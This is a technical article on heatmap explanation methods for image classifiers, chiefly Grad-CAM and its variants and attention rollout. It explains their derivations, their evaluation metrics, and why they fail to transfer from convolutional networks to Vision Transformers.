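# Grad-CAM and attention rollout: why class-activation and attention-based explanations fail to transfer across architectures

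## Heatmap explanations and the two kinds of image network

Grad-CAM and attention rollout are methods for explaining image classifiers, neural networks that give a picture a score for each class in a fixed list. Both produce a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers stretched over the picture as a colour overlay. Its hot regions are meant to mark the parts of the picture that the network used. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines activations inside the network with the gradients of one class score. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of a transformer's successive layers.

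Grad-CAM was developed when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks. Many are now Vision Transformers, which work quite differently internally, but people still use Grad-CAM on them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to these models. Of these papers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 either justified using the method on transformers or cited earlier work that had applied Grad-CAM to them.

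### What a heatmap claims

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "dog", and the heatmap highlights the dog's head. The highlighted region might be where the dog is, or it might be what raised the dog score, so that covering it would lower the score more than covering another region of the same size. Only the second reading is a claim about the network. A heatmap is faithful if it correctly shows what raised the score. Good localisation is a different property, meaning that the heatmap overlaps the region a person would mark as "dog".

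A faithful heatmap will disagree with a human annotation of the object whenever the network uses something other than the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped the network answer "car", a faithful heatmap should highlight the road, and it will then score badly against a box drawn round the car. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a heatmap can also match the human annotation perfectly while the network relies on features outside the annotated region.

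A heatmap can land on an object even if the network made no use of it. One reason is that objects have outlines, and some explanation methods mostly reproduce outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several methods with that of a plain edge detector, which uses no network or training data, and some of the images looked strikingly similar. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps. Guided Backprop, a popular method that passes only positive gradients backwards, gave nearly the same heatmap for the randomized network as for the trained one. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, and they also changed when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

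Grad-CAM passed the test, but passing shows only that the map depends in some way on the learned weights, which is necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient. The test also predates the Vision Transformer by two years, so it provides no direct evidence about Grad-CAM on that architecture.

### From image to score in a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, then slides more filters across the results, over many layers. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel, and the channels at one layer make up the feature map. Each cell's position in the grid corresponds to a position in the image, so the top-left cell responds to the top-left of the image, though in deep layers it also depends on a wide area around that spot.

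Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In VGGnet-GAP, one of the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built, the last feature map has 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Two short steps lead from there to the class scores. Global average pooling replaces each channel's 196 numbers by their mean, and a linear classifier multiplies each mean by a weight for the class in question and adds up the products:

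$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{196}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues use a sum instead of a mean, which only rescales the weights. If two channels have means of 0.5 and 0.2 and dog weights of 2 and −1, the dog score is 0.8.

The readout counts every location equally, so if a channel's bright spot moves from one corner to another, neither its mean nor the score changes. Because the readout is a weighted sum, the score splits exactly into 196 contributions, one per cell.

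Many convolutional networks lack this readout. The original VGGnet ended in fully connected layers, which give each location its own weights. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### From image to score in a Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pieces of images instead of words. The network splits the same photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector, the patch token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, this vector also happens to have 768 entries. The network adds a learned position vector to every token, since nothing else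 records where a patch came from. It also puts an extra token, [CLS], which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens.

They then pass through 12 layers, each with two halves. The first half is attention, and it is the only place where tokens exchange information. Twelve attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention matrix

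$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

a table of 197 by 197 weights in which each row sums to one. Row $i$ holds the weights with which token $i$ averages the values of all the tokens, so the head's output is $A v$. If the [CLS] row puts 0.7 on a patch of the dog's ear and 0.3 on a patch of grass, the head hands the [CLS] token 0.7 times the ear's value plus 0.3 times the grass's value. Should the ear's value vector be close to zero, that large weight delivers almost nothing. The attention matrix alone gives no hint of this.

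The network joins the twelve outputs end to end, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the vector that each token had before. This addition is the residual path: a token's old content travels past the layer unchanged and the layer only contributes a correction. The second half of the layer is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each token separately, again with a residual path around it. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift, comes before each half. In symbols, with $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens entering layer $\ell$:

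$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is the multi-head attention just described and LN is layer normalisation.

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the [CLS] token, not the other 196. Whatever a patch contributed to the dog score must therefore have reached [CLS] earlier, through attention. This readout is a design choice, and other transformers use different ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens, as a convolutional network would, and it worked about as well once they had changed the learning rate. Two Vision Transformers of the same size and similar accuracy can therefore have different readouts, and an explanation method that depends on the readout will work differently on them.

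Both architectures have a 14 by 14 grid with a vector in every cell, but they mix information between cells differently. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells, whereas any token in the transformer can draw on any other from the first layer onwards. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attend to most of the image. By layer 12, the token that began as the dog's ear still has the ear's place in the sequence, but its content may come from anywhere in the picture.

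### Four ways to score a heatmap

Most experiments on heatmaps report some of these metrics: IoU and the pointing game, which measure localisation, and two AUCs (areas under a curve), which measure faithfulness.

- Intersection over union (IoU): keep the hot cells, then divide the number they share with the marked region by the number in either. If the dog fills 40 cells, 30 cells are hot and 20 are both, IoU is 20/50 = 0.4.
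- Pointing game: count a hit when the single hottest point falls on the marked object. Hits on 70 images out of 100 give 70%.
- Deletion AUC, lower is better: remove patches from the image, hottest first, and take the area under the curve of the class probability. If the probability runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 as the removed share goes from nothing to everything in quarters, the area is about 0.21.
- Insertion AUC, higher is better: start from an empty or blurred image and restore patches, hottest first. Probabilities of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 give about 0.69.

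None of these means much without a baseline. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the pointing game, included a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. It scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC07 photographs, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. That was slightly above the 68.1% that layer-wise relevance propagation, a real explanation method, scored on one of the networks. On the more crowded COCO images, the baseline scored 27.7%.

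The natural baseline for deletion and insertion is a random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), whose final maps also have 14 by 14 cells, reports a deletion AUC of 0.081 for Grad-CAM against 0.211 for random order, and an insertion AUC of 0.888 against 0.605. These wide gaps are good evidence that the hot cells mattered to that network.

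Removing a patch means putting something else in its place. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed both AUCs in their present form, noticed that an oval region restored onto a plain canvas can be mistaken for a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant fill for deletion. The removal procedure can determine whether a heatmap appears to beat random order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When patches were painted black, Grad-CAM's deletion AUC was 0.347 and random order's was 0.355, almost a tie. When patches were blocked inside the attention computation, so that the network received nothing from them, Grad-CAM got 0.336 and random order 0.512. The heatmaps and the network were the same in both tests. Deletion scores from papers with different removal procedures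 are therefore not comparable, and a method that seems no better than random may have been tested with a bad removal procedure.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, both in the ordinary way and with an extra term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra term raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36%. Insertion AUC improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion AUC worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third faithfulness measure stayed at 0.57. The changes in insertion and deletion AUC were smaller than the variation between folds of the data, which was about 0.07. The maps therefore located the tumours better but showed no consistent sign of becoming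 more faithful.

Both versions classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the hottest point lay inside the tumour in only 7% and 13% of cases. Earlier work on this dataset had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as the choice of brain slice, are enough to predict the tumour type. The pointing game cannot show whether the heatmaps accurately reflect a network that relies on such cues or misrepresent one that relies on the tumour itself.

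*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied networks trained on data with a deliberate shortcut and found that more plausible heatmaps did not imply less reliance on the shortcut. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which heatmaps are faithful but poorly localised because the network uses context.

### What it means for a method to transfer

An explanation method transfers to a new architecture if the same formula still measures the same thing there. For Grad-CAM, that means identifying which places in the image raised a particular class score. Producing a heatmap doesn't show that the method has transferred, because any 196 numbers can be arranged in a 14 by 14 grid and coloured. Transfer can fail in three ways.

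An explanation method may be undefined on a different architecture. Attention rollout is undefined on VGGnet-GAP because that network has no attention matrices to multiply. Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer is less clear-cut. The formula needs a feature map, and a transformer has several candidates in every layer and more than one way to weight them by gradients. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches). For one photograph of a terrier, some of the maps they computed concentrated on the dog, while others were almost inverted. "Grad-CAM on a ViT" therefore refers to a particular heatmap only if the feature map and the weighting are also specified.

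A method can also be computable on an architecture but produce a map that means something else. Attention rollout can be computed on a standard Vision Transformer, but its formula doesn't include the class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "dog" and "cat" maps are identical. The map therefore cannot show the evidence for "dog" as opposed to "cat". This failure is the hardest to notice because the code runs and the picture often looks reasonable.

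Finally, the code may be wrong. A ViT-Base layer outputs 197 tokens and the grid has 196 cells, so the programmer has to drop [CLS], which comes first. Dropping the last token instead also leaves 196 values, so the program runs without an error but draws each patch's value one cell too far to the right, with [CLS] in the top-left corner.

A nearly blank heatmap can come from a bug or from a correct calculation, which makes the cause hard to diagnose. Wall and colleagues got nearly blank maps from the last layer of a standard Vision Transformer when they averaged gradients over the patch tokens. Their arithmetic was correct, but the classifier uses only the [CLS] token, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the score.

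## How CAM and Grad-CAM work in a convolutional network

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues designed for networks that end in global average pooling and a linear classifier. In those networks, the class score is exactly the mean of the CAM heatmap's values plus a constant. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap there, except that it rescales the values and sets negative ones to zero. It also runs on convolutional networks that end in other layers, but the heatmap can then miss locations that affected the class score or highlight ones that the network ignored.

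### CAM splits the class score by location

In VGGnet-GAP, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the channel means, plus a bias $b_c$ that is the same for every image. Writing out the means and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{196}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) + b_c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c,$$

$$\text{where}\quad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

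The class activation map $M_c$ is the cell-by-cell sum of the channels' grids, each multiplied by that channel's weight for the class. The map cannot show the bias, because the bias belongs to no location. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, since it made almost no difference to accuracy.

In a grid with only two cells and two channels, channel 1 might have activations 4 and 0 and channel 2 might have 1 and 3, with dog weights of 2 and −1. Both channel means are 2, so the dog score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. The map's first cell is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 and its second is 2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3. Their mean is also 2, but the separate values show that the first location raised the score and the second lowered it.

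The last step is to enlarge the small grid to the size of the photograph and overlay it. The maps differ between classes because the weights do. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the "dome" map covered the round upper part and the "palace" map covered the flat lower part. Each map explains one class's raw score, not its probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. A region that raises the "dome" and "palace" scores equally is therefore highlighted in both maps, even though it doesn't favour either class over the other.

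### Grad-CAM takes the weights from gradients

CAM needs one weight for each pair of channel and class. The original VGG-16, with its fully connected layers, has no such weights, which is why Zhou and colleagues had to modify and retrain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by computing the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

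$Z$ is the number of cells. The gradient at a cell is the rate at which the class score changes with the activation there. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel, then takes the weighted sum of the channels, as CAM does. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

On a network with CAM's readout, each activation $f_k(x,y)$ enters the score exactly once, multiplied by $w_k^c/196$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/196$ in every cell, and averaging 196 equal numbers changes nothing. It follows that

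$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{1}{196}\,M_c(x,y)\Big).$$

The factor 1/196 disappears when the software rescales the map for display. In the two-cell example, the gradients are 1 and −0.5, which give Grad-CAM values of 3.5 and −1.5, half the CAM values. The ReLU then leaves 3.5 unchanged and replaces −1.5 with 0.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without it, the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, with the ReLU, the map no longer accounts for the whole score. The values 3.5 and 0 don't show that the second location counted against "dog".

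In the Grad-CAM paper's main comparison, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had a top-1 localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the retrained version. Grad-CAM's error was lower because the unmodified network classified more images correctly (30.38% error against 33.40%), and an answer counts as correct only if the class is right too. Among correctly classified images, these figures imply that Grad-CAM found the object in about 62% of cases and CAM in about 64%, so they don't show that Grad-CAM draws better maps. Its advantage was that it could explain a network without first making it less accurate.

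### What the derivation uses

The equality between the two methods, and the reading of the map as a picture of the evidence, rest on four conditions:

- The target layer, whose activations and gradients Grad-CAM combines, has a spatial grid. Convolutional layers have one by construction.
- The score gives every location equal weight. Each cell enters the mean with the same factor, 1/196.
- A channel's weight for a class does not vary with position. An activation of 4 in channel 1 adds as much to the dog score from a corner as from the centre.
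- Each cell still corresponds to nearby pixels. The algebra never uses this, but stretching the grid over the photograph does.

The second and third conditions are easy to confuse. A readout that gave the central cells double weight in every channel would break the condition of equal weight, but the channels would keep the same relative importance everywhere. A fully connected layer applied directly to the grid usually breaks both conditions, since it can give a channel's activation a positive weight at the top of the image and a negative weight at the bottom.

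For the map to split the score exactly, the score must also be a linear function of the channel means. If a small network with its own ReLUs follows the pooling, the gradient is still the same in every cell of a channel, but the map describes only how the score responds to small changes.

Wall and colleagues list a further assumption, that each channel encodes a meaningful visual pattern. CAM's split by location doesn't depend on this assumption, because the arithmetic holds even if no one can tell what any channel responds to.

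### When locations count differently

Suppose one channel has activations of 2 and 1 at two locations, and a fully connected layer computes the score as 3 times the first minus 3 times the second, which is 3. The gradients are 3 and −3. Grad-CAM averages them to 0, which removes the information about how each location affected the score. It then multiplies both activations by 0, so the map is blank even though the score is positive and both locations affected it.

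Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying before averaging anything. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own location and then sums over the channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

In the example this gives 6 and −3, which add up to the score of 3. A blank map is only one of the possible errors, as other weights for the same two activations show:

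| Weights at the two locations | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| 3 and −3 | 3 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 |
| 3 and −1 | 5 | 2, 1 | 6, −1 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 3, 1.5 | 6, 0 |

After rescaling for display, Grad-CAM's maps for the first, third and fourth rows are identical, with the second location half as bright as the first. But the second location added 3 to the score in the first row, subtracted 1 in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, it can only reproduce that channel's activation pattern or invert it.

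Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, provided it is applied to the last convolutional layer. This is because the gradient at a location in such a network is the classifier's weight for that location, so the products in HiResCAM are the terms that the network adds to the bias to get the score.

If a network applies global average pooling before its linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin name the widely used ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families as examples. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee.

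With global max pooling, the class score depends on only one cell per channel, the one with the largest activation. The gradient is zero at every other cell, but Grad-CAM averages it over the channel and applies the resulting weight to every cell. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with both average and max pooling and drew CAM maps for each. Top-1 localisation error was 56.40% with average pooling and 57.78% with max pooling. This gap of 1.4 points is small, given that the map accounts exactly for the score only in the network with average pooling.

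*SVD-Fusion CAM* measures how much the averaging discards. In a table of gradients with one row per cell and one column per channel, Grad-CAM replaces each column with its mean. The paper proves that the size of the remainder, which is the original table minus these means, limits how wrong the resulting weights can be about small changes in the activations. The remainder is zero only when every column is constant, as in CAM's readout. For the gradients 3 and −3, the mean is zero, so the remainder is the entire gradient. The same proof shows that replacing Grad-CAM's flat spatial pattern with one fitted to the gradients never gives a larger bound. Keeping the whole table gives HiResCAM. Because the result concerns a worst-case bound, it doesn't establish which map is better for a particular photograph.

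To measure how much the maps differ in practice, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that both ended in one fully connected layer without average pooling, and fine-tuned them on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, as the proof guarantees. A
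 comparison of 250 pairs of maps by paid workers was more informative. For most classes, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the marked objects, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet.

On these networks, Grad-CAM's map looks better to people even though it misstates the computation. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlight over more of the object than the classifier used. The wider highlight is useful for outlining objects without drawing the outlines by hand, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what the classifier relied on. In their chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

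Localisation also doesn't reliably separate networks on which Grad-CAM is exact from those on which it isn't. In *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023) trained several networks to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. They scored localisation by subtracting the average heat outside the marked region from the average heat inside it. VGG-16, which normally ends in fully connected layers, scored 0.186. Four ResNets, whose standard readout makes Grad-CAM equal to CAM, scored between 0.133 and 0.183.

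### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a full-sized version of the last row of the table above, where a location with weight 0 still lights up. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16 to keep a 14 by 14 feature map, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. They then trained the network on ImageNet, where it was still a reasonable classifier, with 66.5% top-1 accuracy against 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

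The network is built so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect any score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the ignored band. For one set they joined two ImageNet photographs, and for the other they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another. These images are a hard test for Grad-CAM because the upper animal gives certain channels a high weight, and the method applies that same weight where those channels respond to the lower animal.

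All the methods tested except HiResCAM put some heat in the ignored band. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much by taking the square root of the sum of the map's squared values in the band and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM's average ratio was 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. A correct map would score zero and a uniform map 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the part that the network could use. EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern in the activations and ignores the class, scored 51.7% and 55.8%, no better than a uniform map.

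They also proved a theorem about a small random network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and the lower half of the image blocked. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the blocked half. This expected value is an average over random weights, and the final ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the theorem does not imply that Grad-CAM highlights the blocked half in every such network. The theorem also does not cover trained networks, so the VGG experiment matters more.

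Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to one linear layer by noting that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a ResNet averages over locations before its linear layer, whereas the network in the theorem gives each location its own weights. A standard ResNet's readout cannot block only some of the cells, because its pooling weights them all equally. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting Grad-CAM on networks that treat locations differently, but it provides none for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet.

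HiResCAM scored exactly zero in the ignored band because the gradient there is zero, but its maps also left out pixels that the classifier could use. The classifier used the top five rows of cells, which would cover the top 80 pixel rows if each cell represented only its own block of 16. Stacked convolutions widen the area that each cell depends on, so these five rows respond to pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM's stretched map was zero from row 89 downwards, which left 61% of the image blank although only 24% was unusable. The map identified the right cells, but those cells did not correspond closely enough to the pixels beneath them. Multiplying before averaging therefore fixes the second and third conditions but not the fourth.

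### What Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM change

Later variants change the weights in Grad-CAM's formula. They all still use the grid and stretch the result over the photograph, so they also need cells that correspond to nearby pixels.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to produce better maps for photographs with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM often highlights only one. In the paper's example, three channels respond to parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. If the gradient is 1 in each of these cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts almost vanish from the map. Grad-CAM++ instead computes each channel's weight as a weighted sum of its positive gradients, with coefficients meant to compensate for such differences in size.

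In practice, the coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for VGG16 on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all were close to 1/2, apart from a few numerically unstable outliers that reached −1.4 million. Rescaling the heatmap cancels a constant factor of 1/2, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. The heatmaps from this simpler method and Grad-CAM++ were nearly identical.

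Grad-CAM++ still applies one weight per channel equally at every location. For the gradients 3 and −3, averaging only the positive part gives a weight of 1.5 and a map of 3 and 1.5. The map is no longer blank, but the location that lowered the score now looks like evidence for the class. In the experiment with the ignored band, Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8% on the joined photographs, worse than Grad-CAM. It also differs from CAM on networks where CAM is exact, because it drops every channel with a negative class weight.

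*Score-CAM* (Wang et al., 2019) avoids gradients because they can be close to zero even when a feature matters. For example, suppose a score rises with the total activation but stops rising at a total of 1. With activations of 2 and 1, the gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give blank maps, although removing both activations would reduce the score to 0. Score-CAM stretches each channel to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. A higher class score gives the channel a larger weight.

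Score-CAM runs the network once per channel, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* found it roughly eight times slower than the gradient methods. Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM by keeping only the half of each image with the highest heatmap values. The class score fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM because the method chooses its weights by masking images in a very similar way. Score-CAM also keeps a single weight per channel, and its ratio in the ignored band was 19.9%, only slightly below Grad-CAM's.

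Of the three methods, only LayerCAM drops the single weight. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes how it multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location, as HiResCAM does, but first replaces negative gradients with zero. For the gradients 3 and −3, it gives 6 and 0. The map correctly shows no positive evidence at the second location, but it omits the evidence against the class, and its values no longer add up to the score.

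Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localisation became progressively worse towards earlier layers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to give usable maps at those layers, where the grid is finer. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) attributes the coarse maps of most CAM methods to their global weights, which confine the methods to deep layers.

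A finer grid helps more with small objects than with large ones. No weighting scheme can show detail smaller than a cell, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that combining layers starts to help when the object covers fewer than about four cells. In its experiments, combining layers raised the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

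## What Grad-CAM computes on a Vision Transformer

Grad-CAM requires a choice of which internal tensor to use as the feature map when it is applied to a Vision Transformer. In the last layer, most candidates give a map of zeros because the standard classifier computes its score from the [CLS] token alone. The input to the last attention step is a common choice that avoids this problem. The resulting map looks reasonable, but averaging the gradients removes the differences in how strongly [CLS] attended to each patch.

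### From tokens to a grid

For ViT-Base, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the class "dog", a typical port of Grad-CAM has six steps:

1. Run the network and record one internal tensor, such as the output of the first layer normalisation in layer 12. It has 197 rows, one per token, and 768 columns.
2. Backpropagate the dog score to that tensor, which gives a gradient for every entry.
3. Drop the rows that belong to no patch. ViT-Base has one, [CLS]. The DeiT family of transformers adds a distillation token, and some newer networks add register tokens, which give the network a place to store global information.
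4. Treat each of the 768 columns as a channel and average its 196 gradients to get one weight.
5. For each patch, multiply its 768 entries by these weights, add up the products and set a negative total to zero.
6. Arrange the 196 totals in 14 rows of 14, in the order in which the network cut up the photograph, and enlarge the grid.

Steps 4 and 5 apply the convolutional formula to tokens instead of cells. Treating columns as channels is defensible because the same learned weights produce a given column for every token, much as one filter produces a whole channel.

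The last step assumes that each token still corresponds to its original patch after many layers. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, cites earlier work showing that residual paths preserve tokens' location information to the end of the network. Wall and colleagues are more cautious because every attention step mixes information from other patches into the token. The two positions are compatible because the grid shows only a token's location, not the source of its content.

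### Six tensors and two kinds of weight

Step 1 does not specify which tensor to use. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in every layer, in the order the network computes them. The last column of the table applies to classifiers that use only [CLS].

| Label | Tensor | Size in ViT-Base | Patch-average map in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Output of the first layer normalisation | 197 × 768 | Usually not blank |
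| F2 | Attention matrix of one head | 197 × 197 | Blank |
| F3 | Output of one head, before the heads are joined | 197 × 64 | Blank |
| F4 | Output of the second layer normalisation | 197 × 768 | Blank |
| F5 | Output of the MLP, before the residual addition | 197 × 768 | Blank |
| F6 | Output of the whole layer | 197 × 768 | Blank |

They leave out the sum between the attention half and the MLP half because they consider it more like a residual representation than an activation map. F6 is also a residual sum, so this exclusion looks arbitrary.

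F2 and F3 exist once per head, so one must also choose whether to sum over heads before or after the ReLU. If two heads give a patch the values 2 and −3, summing before the ReLU gives 0, while applying the ReLU to each head first gives 2. For F2, the heads act as channels, and the grid usually comes from the [CLS] row, whose 196 patch entries are the weights [CLS] gives to the patches.

The weights in step 4 can also be chosen differently. Instead of averaging the gradients over the patches, one can take the gradients in the [CLS] row and apply them to the patch rows. With 12 layers, six tensors and two kinds of weight, ViT-B/16 has 144 possible maps. The plain [CLS] attention in each layer adds another 12, not counting the two ways of combining heads.

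In Wall and colleagues' example photograph, the middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one, so people may be inclined to choose the layer by looking at the results. For one comparison in *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) reported searching over the layers and using the one where Grad-CAM scored best. This gives Grad-CAM a fair chance as a baseline, but someone explaining a single prediction usually doesn't have the annotated images needed for such a search.

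### Why the last layer gives a blank map

Let $z'_i$ be token $i$ just after the attention half of the last layer, including the residual addition. The rest of the network computes

$$z_i = z'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_i)), \qquad S_c = u_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_{\mathrm{CLS}}) + b_c,$$

where $u_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$. Everything in the first equation acts on one token at a time. The second equation uses only [CLS]. The score therefore depends on $z'_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ and on no other token, so for every patch $i$

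$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z'_i} = 0.$$

The same argument applies to F4, F5 and F6, because a patch's row in each of them can affect only that patch's final token. It also applies to F3, where row $i$ of a head's output goes only to token $i$, and to F2, where row $i$ affects only what token $i$ receives. In all these cases, only the [CLS] row can have non-zero gradients, so averaging over the patch rows gives a weight of zero, and the map is zero for every photograph and class.

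HiResCAM fixes the blank map from the fully connected layer, where positive and negative gradients cancelled when averaged, by multiplying each gradient by its activation without averaging first. That doesn't help here because the gradient at every patch is zero.

Using the [CLS] gradients as weights produces a map from these tensors, but at F6 the map shows how closely each final patch token matches the direction in which a change to [CLS] would raise the dog score. Replacing all 196 final patch tokens with random numbers would completely change the map without changing the dog score. Cheng (2025) also points out that reading the class token instead of pooling leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. The map may still find the dog, but these tokens contribute nothing to the score, so it cannot show their contribution.

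Chefer, Gur and Wolf encountered the zero gradients in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). They then used the [CLS] token of the last attention layer as the feature map, which they described as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues classify this as an attention-based map, closest to F2, and note that the 2021 paper doesn't derive it from Grad-CAM or fully specify how it combines the heads. When a paper reports that a new method beats "Grad-CAM" on a transformer, the result may therefore apply only to this version.

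The proof also depends on the readout. If the classifier averages the final patch tokens, as in the variant Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried, every patch has a path to the score and F6 has non-zero gradients. In some other networks, such as SigLIP, a learned query attends to the final patch tokens, as Bousselham and colleagues describe. The patch gradients in these networks are also non-zero, but they differ between patches.

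### Why the input to the last attention step works

F1 in the last layer comes before the attention step, in which [CLS] is updated using each patch's key and value. Both are computed from the patch's row in F1, so changing that row can affect the score through the patch's value or through the attention weight it receives from [CLS]. The gradients are therefore generally non-zero.

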